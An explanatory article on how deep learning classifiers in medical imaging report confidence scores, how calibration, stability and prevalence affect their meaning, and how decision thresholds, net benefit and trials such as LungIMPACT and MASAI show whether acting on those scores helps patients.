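# Confidence and Stability of Deep Learning Classifiers in Medical Image Diagnosis

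## What an image classifier reports and who acts on it

A deep learning classifier is a computer program that sorts images into categories, or labels, after training on many examples with known answers. A medical image may be a mammogram, a chest X-ray, a photograph of the retina or a microscope slide, and the labels may be simply "cancer" and "no cancer". Most medical devices that use artificial intelligence (AI) are for imaging. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by the end of 2025, including 331 that year. Radiology accounted for more than three quarters of the authorisations from 2023 to 2025. Authorisation permits a device to be sold, but Lee and Youn warn that it does not mean the device has been adopted.

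A classifier gives each image a number, called its score. The score affects a patient when somebody ties an action to it. In screening, a woman whose image scores above a set value, called the decision threshold, comes back for more imaging, while a woman whose image scores below it waits until the next screening round. Whether this is a sound way to treat patients depends first on what the score means.

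### From pixels to percentages

An image enters the network as a grid of brightness values. In the most common design, the first layer multiplies small patches of the grid by constants called weights and adds up the results, so its outputs are large where the image contains simple patterns such as edges. Each later layer does much the same to the previous layer's outputs and so responds to larger and more complicated patterns. The last layer produces one number, called a logit, for each label. A logit can be negative or positive, has no unit, and is only meaningful in comparison with the other logits. The label with the largest logit ranks first.

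The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$, one for each of $C$ labels, the output for label $c$ is

$$\text{softmax}(z)_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}}.$$

Suppose a chest X-ray network has three labels, pneumonia, heart failure and normal, and produces the logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The classifier's confidence is the probability it reports for its leading label, which here is 67% for pneumonia.

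The network's weights are set by training. For every training image, the training program compares the softmax output with a reference label, usually from a doctor or a biopsy, and computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the output for the correct label. An output of 67% for the correct label gives a penalty of 0.41, and an output of 1% gives 4.6. The program then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this many thousands of times. On average, the penalty is lowest when the outputs equal the true probabilities, so there is some reason to hope that a trained network will report probabilities. Humpherys and Jones (2026) make this point in *Accuracy Is Not Risk* before describing how a network's output can still mislead the people who use it.

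### Why the output need not be the probability of disease

Softmax outputs sum to one for any image, so the chest X-ray network would also give a photograph of a shoe three percentages adding up to 100. *MedFormer-UR* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in medical image networks, points out that softmax encodes the relative preference among labels but not the amount of evidence behind it. For example, logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same 67%, 24% and 9% as logits of 2, 1 and 0, because only the differences between logits affect the result. Networks of this kind are often overconfident on ambiguous images and on images unlike those in their training set.

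Classifiers can be overconfident on ordinary images too. Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, describe accurate medical models that are frequently highly confident in wrong answers. Temperature scaling, a common correction that *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) calls the simplest effective one, divides all the logits by one constant before the softmax. With a constant of 2, the X-ray example's logits become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in pneumonia falls from 67% to 51%, but the ranking of the labels doesn't change. Two networks can therefore give every image the same label with very different confidence, and counting right and wrong labels can't show which network's confidence is more reliable.

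*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that physicians may disagree about the same image. A network trained on one radiologist's readings therefore estimates, at best, how that radiologist would label the image. Humpherys and Jones work through a hypothetical case from breast imaging, where the standard category "probably benign" is for lesions with at most about a 2% chance of being malignant. Suppose a classifier gives a lesion a 70% chance of belonging in that category and a 30% chance of belonging in the next one up, and the cancer rates in the two categories are 1% and 6%. The lesion's risk of cancer is then 0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 6% = 2.5%. This is above the 2% limit for "probably benign", yet someone who saw only that top-ranked label would estimate the risk at 1%.

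A network's outputs also depend on how common each label was in its training data. If the classifier in this example was trained on a population where the two categories occur in a ratio of 90 to 10, and a clinic with a ratio of 60 to 40 uses it unchanged, the correct probabilities for the same image are 28% and 72%. The other label becomes the more likely one, and the cancer risk rises to 4.6%.

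The manufacturer of a commercial product may convert the network's output into a scale it thinks readers will find convenient. MammoScreen, a program for screening mammograms, gives a score from 1 to 10 that combines the probability of malignancy with the algorithm's degree of confidence, as Imaging Technology News (2021) reported. Other scores concern future disease. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2026), DeepHealth's Mammo Risk predicts breast cancer over the next five years from a 3D mammogram. A woman with a high score may have no tumour at the time of the scan.

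### Sensitivity, specificity and what a positive result means

A decision threshold turns the score into a positive or negative test result, which can then be assessed by the standard measures for medical tests. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. IDx-DR, a program that looks for eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina, had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in trials with 900 patients, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a review of such systems. It therefore missed about 13 of every 100 patients who had the condition and raised a false alarm for about 9 of every 100 who did not.

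Both figures are measured at a single threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms, so where to set it depends on how the harm of a missed case compares with the harm of a needless test. Researchers describe a classifier across all thresholds with the AUC, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no better than chance. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it. A high AUC is therefore no evidence that a score of 80% means an 80% chance of disease.

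Patients and doctors usually want to know how likely the disease is given the result. For a positive result, this is the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. The negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct. The positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence, the share of the tested population that has the disease.

Take a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and use it to screen 10,000 people of whom 1%, or 100, have the disease. The test finds 90 of the 100 and misses 10. Of the 9,900 healthy people it wrongly calls 5% positive, which is 495. There are now 585 people with a positive result, and 90 of them are ill:

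$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} = \frac{90}{585} \approx 15\%.$$

So a positive result from a test that seems very good means roughly a 15% chance of disease. A negative result is reassuring, since only 10 of the 9,415 people who get one are ill, about one in a thousand. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, a positive result from the same test means an 82% chance of disease if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

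### Accuracy, calibration, stability and robustness

People who call a classifier "reliable" may have any of four properties in mind, and a classifier can have one without the others.

Accuracy is the share of cases that get the right label. When disease is rare, a useless program can still have high accuracy. Vara, a Berlin company that makes breast screening software, says around 97% of screening examinations are normal. A program that labelled every mammogram normal would be right about 97% of the time but would never find a cancer. This is why sensitivity and specificity are reported separately.

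Calibration is agreement between reported probabilities and observed frequencies. If a classifier gives each of 200 mole photographs an 80% probability of melanoma, and biopsies find melanoma in 160 of them, the classifier is well calibrated at that level. If biopsies find it in only 120, a dermatologist who passes the 80% figure on to patients overstates their risk by a third, even if the classifier is excellent at ranking suspicious moles above harmless ones. A well-calibrated classifier can still be uninformative. Humpherys and Jones give the extreme case of a program that ignores the image and reports the population's prevalence for every patient. It is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish between patients. Calibration describes groups of patients who receive the same probability, and actual risk may vary considerably within a group.

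A classifier is stable if the same patient gets the same output when someone retakes the image or the developer retrains the model. For example, if a nurse photographs a diabetic patient's retina twice in five minutes, the classifier might score the images 0.48 and 0.53. With a referral threshold of 0.50, only the second photograph would send the patient to a specialist. A change from 0.08 to 0.13 would not affect the referral. Average instability across all patients can hide this problem, since most patients in a screening programme may have scores far from the threshold. A stable classifier can also be wrong, for example if it misses the same faint tumour on every repeat image.

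Robustness is the stability of a classifier's output when the input changes in ways that should not matter. For example, a hospital might start storing its chest X-rays with stronger file compression. Radiologists notice no difference, but the score for a small lung nodule on the same exposure drops from 0.70 to 0.30, below the threshold. Larger changes of this sort are a practical concern for manufacturers. Vara, which has a commercial interest in sounding confident, concedes that an AI system's performance can drift with new hardware, new sites or a changing screening population.

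### Four jobs for a score

How much these failings matter depends on who acts on the score and how much they can still correct. Hospitals and screening programmes use scores in four main ways.

In the mildest use, the program moves suspicious images to the top of the radiologist's worklist, and a radiologist still reads every image. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested one such program, Qure.ai's qXR for chest X-rays, in LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five English hospital trusts (*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*). According to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, qXR's users get a copy of the X-ray with the suspect region marked, labels for the findings and a priority for urgent cases.

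According to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, the trial covered 93,326 X-rays. The median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34. The median time from X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the program and 46 without, which was not a statistically significant difference. Faster reports did not significantly speed up diagnosis because patients still had to wait for a CT appointment, a clinic slot and a specialist meeting. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis* reported that the investigators advised against using the program to reorder worklists in this setting. The result comes from one pathway with long queues after the X-ray report, so it can't safely be extended to stroke, where minutes matter and the treating team may act on the alert directly.

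A score can also assist a reader. Early programs of this type only marked a region for the radiologist to look at, and most current ones also grade how suspicious it is. The Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) describes such tools for chest X-rays as a virtual "second pair of eyes". Half of the National Health Service trusts in England have them, and the plan is for all to have them by 2029. The department credits the tools with faster diagnoses, but its figure is for the time radiologists take to analyse scans. LungIMPACT found that this step could speed up without bringing the diagnosis forward. Assistance also works only if the reader accepts it. In LungIMPACT, the program flagged the X-rays of 53 patients with lung cancer whose radiologist's report mentioned no abnormality. They waited a median of 106 days for their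 diagnosis, against 38 days for patients whose X-ray both the program and the radiologist had judged abnormal.

In a third use, the score selects patients for further testing. At Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital, clinicians run screening mammograms through Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's near-term risk of breast cancer. Women with high scores can have diagnostic imaging, and a biopsy if needed, on the same day. The threshold determines who is offered one of the limited same-day places. Radiologists still interpret the images, so a woman who scores just below the threshold can still get a diagnosis, but she may wait longer for it.

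Finally, a program can issue a result without a clinician. IDx-DR has had FDA permission to do so since 2018. It reads retinal photographs in primary care clinics and picks out the patients who need a specialist. In September 2026 Vara obtained the European certificate for a program that reports some screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist. Every examination that the program does not class as clearly normal still goes to at least one radiologist, and Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, notes that the certificate covers only organised screening, not women who come in with symptoms. She also observes that the company's best-known study tested a different mode of use. According to MedTech Dive, that study included more than 460,000 women and compared ordinary double reading by two radiologists with AI-supported double reading. The cancer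 detection rate was higher with AI support, which is good evidence for AI as an assistant. It is much weaker evidence about mammograms that no radiologist will see, because nobody would catch a cancer that scores just under the threshold. Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt the autonomous mode immediately.

One product may have several roles. The product register Grand Challenge lists Vara's mammography software for adapting the worklist, suggesting a report, verifying a diagnosis, and making a diagnosis without a radiologist. If the software misses a cancer while adapting the worklist, a radiologist still reads the mammogram, but later. If it misses one while diagnosing without a radiologist, the woman gets a normal result and an invitation to the next screening round.

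## How a probability becomes a decision to wait, test or treat

Suppose a classifier estimates from a chest X-ray that a patient has a 5% probability of a serious lung infection. The doctor can wait, order another test or start treatment at once. The best choice also depends on how dangerous the infection and the drug are. Even 5% may justify treatment if the drug is nearly harmless and the infection often kills, but the doctor should wait if the drug is dangerous and most people recover without it.

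The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer turned this reasoning into formulas. Their 1975 paper covers whether to treat when no further test is available. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds the option of testing first.

### Treating without a further test

The 1975 formula needs two quantities, which *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) expresses as differences between outcomes with and without treatment. The benefit $B$ is how much treatment improves the outcome for a patient who has the disease, and the harm $H$ is how much it worsens the outcome for a patient who doesn't. Both must be in the same unit, such as deaths or years of healthy life.

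If the probability of disease is $p$, treatment brings an average gain of $pB$ and an average loss of $(1-p)H$. The gain is larger when

$$p > \frac{H}{H+B}.$$

In an invented example for the lung infection, $B$ is 0.20, so treating 1,000 infected people prevents 200 deaths, and $H$ is 0.02, so treating 1,000 uninfected people does as much harm as 20 deaths. The break-even probability is 0.02/0.22, or 9.1%. Treating 1,000 patients at that probability saves 18 of the 91 who have the infection and does harm equal to 18 deaths among the 909 who don't. The patient at 5% is below the break-even point and should not get the drug if no further test is available. The break-even point depends only on the ratio of $B$ to $H$, and a more effective drug lowers it.

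Scores that predict future disease, like the five-year breast cancer risk in the previous section, need a different formula. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that if the disease is the event that treatment should prevent, the usual formula counts it twice, once in the probability and again in the benefit. For preventive treatment, they calculate the threshold by dividing the harm by the relative risk reduction, the fraction of events that treatment prevents. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) give the example of a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes an equally bad side effect in 1% of the people who take it. The drug is worth taking above a heart attack risk of 10%, because at that risk it prevents a heart attack in 1% of people, which equals the harm. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks,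 the threshold would be 5%.

### Adding a further test

Now suppose the doctor can have a sample taken from the patient's lung and treat only if it is positive. The test has a sensitivity $Se$ of 95% and a specificity $Sp$ of 98%. It also carries a risk $h$ of 0.002, so testing 1,000 people does as much harm as two deaths. These figures describe the lung test, not the classifier, which only provides $p$.

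Compare testing with waiting. A patient without the infection bears the risk of the test and, in 2% of cases, the harm of treatment after a false positive. The average loss is $h + (1-Sp)H$, or 0.0024. A patient with the infection has a 95% chance of getting the benefit of treatment, minus the risk of the test, for an average gain of $Se \cdot B - h$, or 0.188. The same rule as before, harm divided by harm plus benefit, gives the test threshold:

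$$\text{test threshold} = \frac{(1-Sp)H + h}{(1-Sp)H + Se \cdot B} = \frac{0.0024}{0.1904} \approx 1.3\%.$$

The other comparison is between treating at once and testing first. A test would spare 98% of uninfected patients the needless drug, so treating them at once makes them worse off by $Sp \cdot H - h$, or 0.0176. An infected patient is better off by $(1-Se)B + h$, or 0.012, because treatment at once avoids both the 5% chance of a false negative and the risk of the test. The treatment threshold is therefore

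$$\text{treatment threshold} = \frac{Sp \cdot H - h}{Sp \cdot H + (1-Se)B} = \frac{0.0176}{0.0296} \approx 59\%.$$

The doctor should wait if the probability is below 1.3%, treat if it is above 59%, and test if it is in between, so the patient at 5% should have the test. *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) starts from costs instead of benefits. It adds up the average costs of untreated disease, needless treatment and the test itself under each of the three strategies, then finds the probabilities at which two strategies cost the same.

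This table gives the lives saved per 1,000 patients in the example, compared with waiting. Harms count as lives lost.

| Probability of infection | Test, then treat if positive | Treat at once | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −1.4 | −18.9 | Wait |
| 5% | 7.1 | −9.0 | Test |
| 30% | 54.7 | 46.0 | Test |
| 50% | 92.8 | 90.0 | Test |
| 80% | 149.9 | 156.0 | Treat |

A test is most valuable when the doctor would otherwise be undecided about treatment. In *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, Böttcher and Felder (2025) show that a test's advantage over the best alternative peaks at the probability of disease where treating without a test breaks even. In their example, this probability is 9.1%, and the test saves about 15 lives per 1,000 patients at that point.

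They also show that the range in which testing is best shrinks as the test becomes more harmful or costly. If the lung sample carried no risk, testing would be best when the probability of infection was between 0.2% and 66%. Below 0.2%, even a harmless test is useless, because a positive result would leave the probability under 9.1%, which is too low to treat. If the test caused harm worse than 17 deaths per 1,000 patients, it would not be worth doing at any probability.

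The calculation also assumes that the further test works equally well whatever the classifier's score. Böttcher and Felder make a similar assumption when they combine tests, and warn that in practice test results may be correlated. For example, a tumour too faint for a classifier to find on a mammogram may also be hard to see on the follow-up images. The follow-up test's sensitivity would then be lower than the published figure for patients with low scores, which would raise their test threshold.

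### Which errors change the action

In the lung infection example, an error in the reported probability does harm only if it moves the patient across the 1.3% or 59% threshold. Suppose half of the patients with a certain kind of X-ray have the infection, but the classifier reports 5% for all of them. The doctor orders the test either way, so this large error does no harm. Now suppose 3% of the patients have the infection and the classifier reports 1%. The error is only two percentage points, but it leads the doctor to wait instead of testing, which loses 3.3 lives per 1,000 patients.

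Mistakes at the treatment threshold lead to fewer lives lost in this example. If the true probability is 50% and the classifier reports 70%, the doctor skips the test and treats at once, and 2.8 lives per 1,000 are lost, fewer than with the two-point error at the low end. Once a patient is on the wrong side of the test threshold, each percentage point between the true probability and the threshold means 1.9 more lives lost per 1,000, compared with 0.3 at the treatment threshold.

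Close to a threshold, even a tiny error in the reported probability can change the action. The average loss from such a change is small, because the two actions are equally good at the threshold. A doctor who waits when the true probability is 1.4% gives up about 0.3 lives per 1,000 patients. The loss is larger when the true probability is well past the threshold and the reported one is on the other side.

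Overconfidence can produce errors of this kind, because it pushes low probabilities lower and high ones higher. Suppose a two-label classifier's logits are all twice as large as they should be. It then reports a patient's 8% chance of infection as 0.75%, and the doctor waits. Among 1,000 such patients, waiting causes nearly 13 deaths. The AUC would not reveal the problem. A safety check of this classifier should therefore examine its probabilities around 1% and 59%. Its average error over all patients may be a poor guide to its error near either value.

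### Why the most likely label is not enough

A classifier that reports only its leading label leaves out most of the information these decisions need. With two labels, the leading one changes at 50%, which matches neither threshold in the example. Patients with a 0.5% and a 45% chance of infection would both get the label "no infection", although the first should wait and the second should have a test.

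Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, note that 0.5 is often the default threshold and recommend choosing one to suit the situation instead. The choice can depend on capacity as well as on harms and benefits. A clinic with a fixed number of places, such as the same-day mammography clinic in San Francisco, may set its threshold so that it selects as many women as it has places.

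Labels cause further trouble when an image or a set of symptoms has several possible explanations. The 1975 formula deals with one illness that the patient either has or doesn't have, as Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, point out in their commentary on it. Humpherys and Jones calculate the risk of a bad outcome across all the explanations. If $p_i$ is the probability of condition $i$ and $r_i$ is the risk of the outcome among people who have that condition, the patient's risk is

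$$R = \sum_i p_i r_i.$$

Their main example is a patient who comes to an emergency department with chest discomfort. An AI tool gives probabilities for five causes, and a table gives the risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days for each. All the numbers are hypothetical.

| Cause | Probability | 30-day risk with this cause | Events per 1,000 such patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux or similar | 52% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
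| Muscle or joint pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Acute coronary syndrome (blocked heart arteries) | 18% | 15% | 27 |
| Pulmonary embolism (clot in the lung) | 8% | 10% | 8 |
| Aortic dissection (tear in the main artery) | 4% | 50% | 20 |

Reflux is the most probable diagnosis and carries a 0.1% risk of death or cardiac arrest. The average risk across all the possible diagnoses, weighted by their probabilities, is 5.6%, more than fifty times as high. Aortic dissection has a probability of only 4% but accounts for more than a third of the expected deaths and cardiac arrests.

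The label hides the probabilities of the other causes, so a patient whose other likely causes are all harmless looks the same as this one. It can also lead people to apply the risk of patients who have reflux to everyone the tool labels as having it, including patients with missed aortic dissections. A hospital could correct this second problem by following up everyone labelled "reflux" and recording how many died or had a cardiac arrest. It would then know the average risk for the label, but it still couldn't tell the high-risk patients in the group from the others.

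Humpherys and Jones illustrate this with a patient whose insurer pays for a CT scan when the 30-day risk is at least 2%. The patient's risk is 5.6%, so the scan qualifies. The insurer would calculate a risk of 0.1% and refuse the scan if it used only the diagnosis code for reflux, or if it received only the two harmless diagnoses and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 100%. It would also refuse if it required a serious cause to be more likely than not, since the serious causes add up to 30%. The insurer can make the right decision without the full list if it knows that 30% of the probability belongs to unlisted causes with risks between 10% and 50%. It can then calculate that the total risk is between 3.1% and 15.1% and approve the scan.

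In Humpherys and Jones's example from the previous section, a breast lesion was 70% likely to be "probably benign", yet its cancer risk of 2.5% was above that category's limit of about 2%. The leading label is "probably benign" whenever that category's probability exceeds 50%, but the weighted risk stays above 2% until the probability reaches 80%. Between 50% and 80%, a doctor who trusts the label and a doctor who calculates the risk would disagree about whether the lesion is under the limit. Humpherys and Jones add that a calculated risk above the limit is no reason to move the lesion into the next category, because radiologists assign categories by assessing images, not by calculating risk.

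They also give a condition under which the label is good enough. The weighted risk can differ from the leading label's risk by at most the probability that the label is wrong, multiplied by the largest difference in risk between that label and any other. If the label's risk is further than that from the decision threshold, the label and the full set of probabilities must lead to the same decision.

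For the lesion at 70%, the largest possible difference is 30% of 5 percentage points, or 1.5 points. This is more than the one point between the label's risk of 1% and the limit, so the condition fails. At 90%, the largest possible difference is 0.5 points, so the label is sufficient. For the chest patient, the largest possible difference is about 24 points, far more than the 1.9 points between the label's risk and the insurer's threshold. With more than two labels, the two methods can still agree when the condition fails, and agreement does not prove that either is correct.

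The weighted risk can be wrong because the classifier's probabilities are poor, for instance when the disease is more common at the clinic than where the developer trained the classifier. It can also be wrong because the risks in the table don't fit the patient. Two X-rays may both be labelled pneumonia with a probability of 100%, but the patients' risks of death differ if one has a small patch in one lung and the other has both lungs full. Humpherys and Jones show that in such cases the weighted risk can be further from the truth than a well-chosen label, even when every probability is correct. Calibrating the classifier would not help, since the error is in the table.

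Small errors in the table matter when the result is close to the limit. If the cancer risk in each breast imaging category could be off by up to 0.2 percentage points, the lesion's risk would be between 2.3% and 2.7%, still above 2%. If the error could be up to 0.5 points, the risk would be between 2.0% and 3.0% and might not exceed the limit. The chest pain risks describe patients who receive usual care, so they stop being valid if the AI tool changes that care.

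### Net benefit and decision curves

The thresholds above guide the decision about one patient. A hospital considering buying a classifier needs to know whether using it for everyone would do more good than a simpler policy, such as testing all patients or none. In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a measure of this called net benefit. Calculating it requires only a decision threshold and the data from an ordinary validation study.

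They reasoned that a patient's threshold shows how he weighs the two kinds of mistake. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a later paper from the same group, describes a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more. The odds at 20% are one to four, so for him a missed cancer is four times as bad as a needless biopsy. At a threshold of 10%, it would be nine times as bad.

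Net benefit uses these odds to subtract false positives from true positives. For $n$ patients and a threshold $t$,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg describe a hypothetical test for men with a raised result on the standard prostate blood test. Of 1,000 such men, 100 have a high-grade cancer. The new test has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%, so it finds 40 of the cancers and gives 90 false positives. At a threshold of 10%, nine needless biopsies count as much as one cancer found, so the 90 false positives offset 10 cancers. The net benefit is (40 − 10)/1,000, or 0.03, the same as for a test that found 30 cancers per 1,000 men and caused no needless biopsies. Biopsying everyone would find all 100 cancers but cause 900 needless biopsies, for a net benefit of zero,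 the same as biopsying nobody.

The ranking may change with the threshold. A man who would accept a biopsy at a 5% risk of cancer is willing to accept 19 unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found. At that threshold, the test has a net benefit of 0.035, compared with 0.053 for biopsying everyone, so he would do better to skip the test and have the biopsy. A decision curve plots the net benefit of each policy against the threshold, so readers can see which policy is best at each threshold.

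The same comparison applies to the lung infection, where a classifier's output would determine who has the lung sample taken. At the test threshold of 1.3%, one missed infection is as bad as about 78 needless tests. Suppose 5% of patients have the infection, and the classifier detects 75% of them while raising a false alarm for 5% of the rest. Its net benefit is 0.037, slightly below the 0.038 from testing everyone. When a miss is so much worse than a false alarm, a classifier has to be very sensitive to improve on testing all patients.

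An advantage of net benefit over the AUC is that it also falls when a model is poorly calibrated. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a prostate cancer model's predictions by ten. The AUC stays the same, but a man with a 40% risk is told it is 4% and declines the biopsy. They also cite a real prostate model that had a lower net benefit than biopsying all the men at elevated risk, because it underestimated the risk of cancer. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) isolates the part of net benefit that comes from miscalibration. This part grows with the share of patients above the threshold, so it tends to matter most when the threshold is low and many patients exceed it.

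Millard and colleagues show that net benefit generally can't be compared or averaged across thresholds, because the weight given to a false positive changes with the threshold. A model with a net benefit of 0.05 at one threshold and 0.03 at another is not necessarily more useful at the first. Vickers and colleagues warn against using a decision curve to choose the threshold. Researchers evaluating a model should first work out which thresholds are reasonable, given the harms, and then check whether the model is the best policy across that range.

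### When harms are uncertain or differ between patients

The calculations so far rely on numbers for benefit and harm that doctors rarely have. Gouvernet and colleagues write that people have a poor grasp of probabilities and find it difficult to put values on outcomes. They are not surprised that a method based on expected utility, which is an average over possible outcomes, is more accepted for decisions about populations than for decisions about individual patients. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that clinicians have made little use of the method, and that its thresholds often seem implausible when compared with what doctors do in practice. Patients may also differ in what they most want to avoid, such as a missed cancer or surgery.

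One reply is that nobody can avoid using a threshold. Vickers and colleagues point out that if a model gives a man a 40% risk of cancer and no one can say whether that is high or low, the model can't help with the decision. A doctor who orders a biopsy at 40% but not at 4% has a threshold somewhere in between, even if she has never worked it out. Writing down the harms and benefits at least lets other people see them and disagree.

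Rough values are also often enough. Gouvernet and colleagues note that Pauker and Kassirer already proposed varying the numbers to see whether the conclusion changes. In the lung infection example, changing one value at a time gives these thresholds:

| Assumption | Test threshold | Treatment threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 1.3% | 59% |
| Treatment does twice as much harm | 1.5% | 76% |
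| Treatment does half as much good | 2.5% | 72% |
| Test does twice as much harm | 2.3% | 53% |

A patient with a 30% chance of infection should be tested in all four cases, so it doesn't matter which is right. At 2% or 65%, the decision depends on the assumptions, and the patient's view of the risks should carry more weight. Decision curves apply the same idea to whole models. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* accepts that the trade-off between false and true positives is subjective and recommends plotting net benefit over a range of reasonable values. If one policy is best over the whole range, patients with different preferences can all use it.

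This reply works well when patients differ in their thresholds. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* that it works less well when patients differ in how much they gain from treatment. Net benefit counts every true positive equally, even though finding a disease is worth more in a patient who gains more from treatment.

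Their example has two groups of equal size, and half of each group is ill. On a 100-point scale of quality of life, treatment raises ill patients from 34 to 94 in the first group and from 34 to 79 in the second. Needless treatment lowers quality of life by 4 points in the first group and 3 in the second. The ratio of benefit to harm is 15 in both groups, so both have the same treatment threshold of 6.25%. A model identifies 90% of ill patients in the first group and 98% in the second. Its overall net benefit is 0.469, slightly better than the 0.467 for treating everyone. But average quality of life is 91.49 with the model and 91.50 if everyone gets treatment. The difference is tiny, but net benefit is higher for the worse policy because the model misses more ill patients in the group that gains more from treatment.

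Wang and colleagues suggest calculating net benefit separately for each important group. If the model has a higher net benefit than the alternative in every group, differences in how much patients gain from treatment can't reverse the result. If its net benefit is higher in some groups and lower in others, they calculate how unequal the gains would have to be to reverse the result.

Wang and colleagues try this on SCORE2, a European score for the risk of heart disease, with an illustrative 3% threshold for prescribing cholesterol-lowering drugs. Using the score gives better results than treating everyone for women, slightly worse results for men, and better results overall. The overall result would be misleading if the drugs helped men more than 2.16 times as much as women. The best available estimates are a 28% reduction in major vascular events for men and 15% for women, a ratio of 1.87,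 so the result stands, but it would not if the reduction for women were 12%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the score does worse among men because it is poorly calibrated for them. Recalibrating it should remove the conflict between the groups, but a hospital judging somebody else's model may not have the data to do so.

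## What trials found when a score chose the next step

Net benefit calculations use stored data to estimate what would happen if doctors acted on a score. Randomised trials can measure the actual effects, including whether patients turn up for the extra test and whether radiologists miss more when they read alone. Two Swedish randomised trials have used a score to choose the next step in breast screening. The treatment example is a prostate cancer classifier that researchers applied retrospectively to data from an older randomised trial.

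### MASAI: one radiologist or two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious findings on the images, according to Lund University.

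Transpara gives each examination a raw score between 0.0 and 10.0 and uses it to assign one of the ten categories. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, ran it on 13,896 Norwegian examinations with known outcomes. Category 10 included 92.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 40.0% of the interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. It included only 9.1% of the examinations of women without cancer.

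Reserving the second radiologist for scores of 10 therefore saves a lot of work but may miss some cancers. Of the 949 screen-detected cancers in the Norwegian sample, 69 scored below 10, and for 21 of those, only one of the two radiologists had flagged the cancer. A single radiologist might have missed about half of these 21, or around 1% of the cancers found at screening.

MASAI mainly tested whether women in the AI group would have more interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, which also reports that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

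| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group. With about 53,000 women in each group, this corresponds to roughly 82 interval cancers against 93, a gap that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. News coverage nevertheless presented the result as a benefit. ecancer, for example, reported that AI support reduces breast cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%.

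MASAI showed that AI-supported reading was non-inferior to double reading, meaning that its interval cancer rate was not higher by more than a margin chosen in advance. The margin was 20%, or about one additional interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. The upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates was 1.18, just below the limit of 1.20. The data therefore don't rule out a 15% increase, which matters to any screening programme that would not accept one in exchange for the saved work.

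The higher sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031). But sensitivity here counts only known cancers, so it rises when radiologists find more at screening, even if interval cancers stay the same. With 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 in both groups, sensitivity in the AI group would still have been about 78%.

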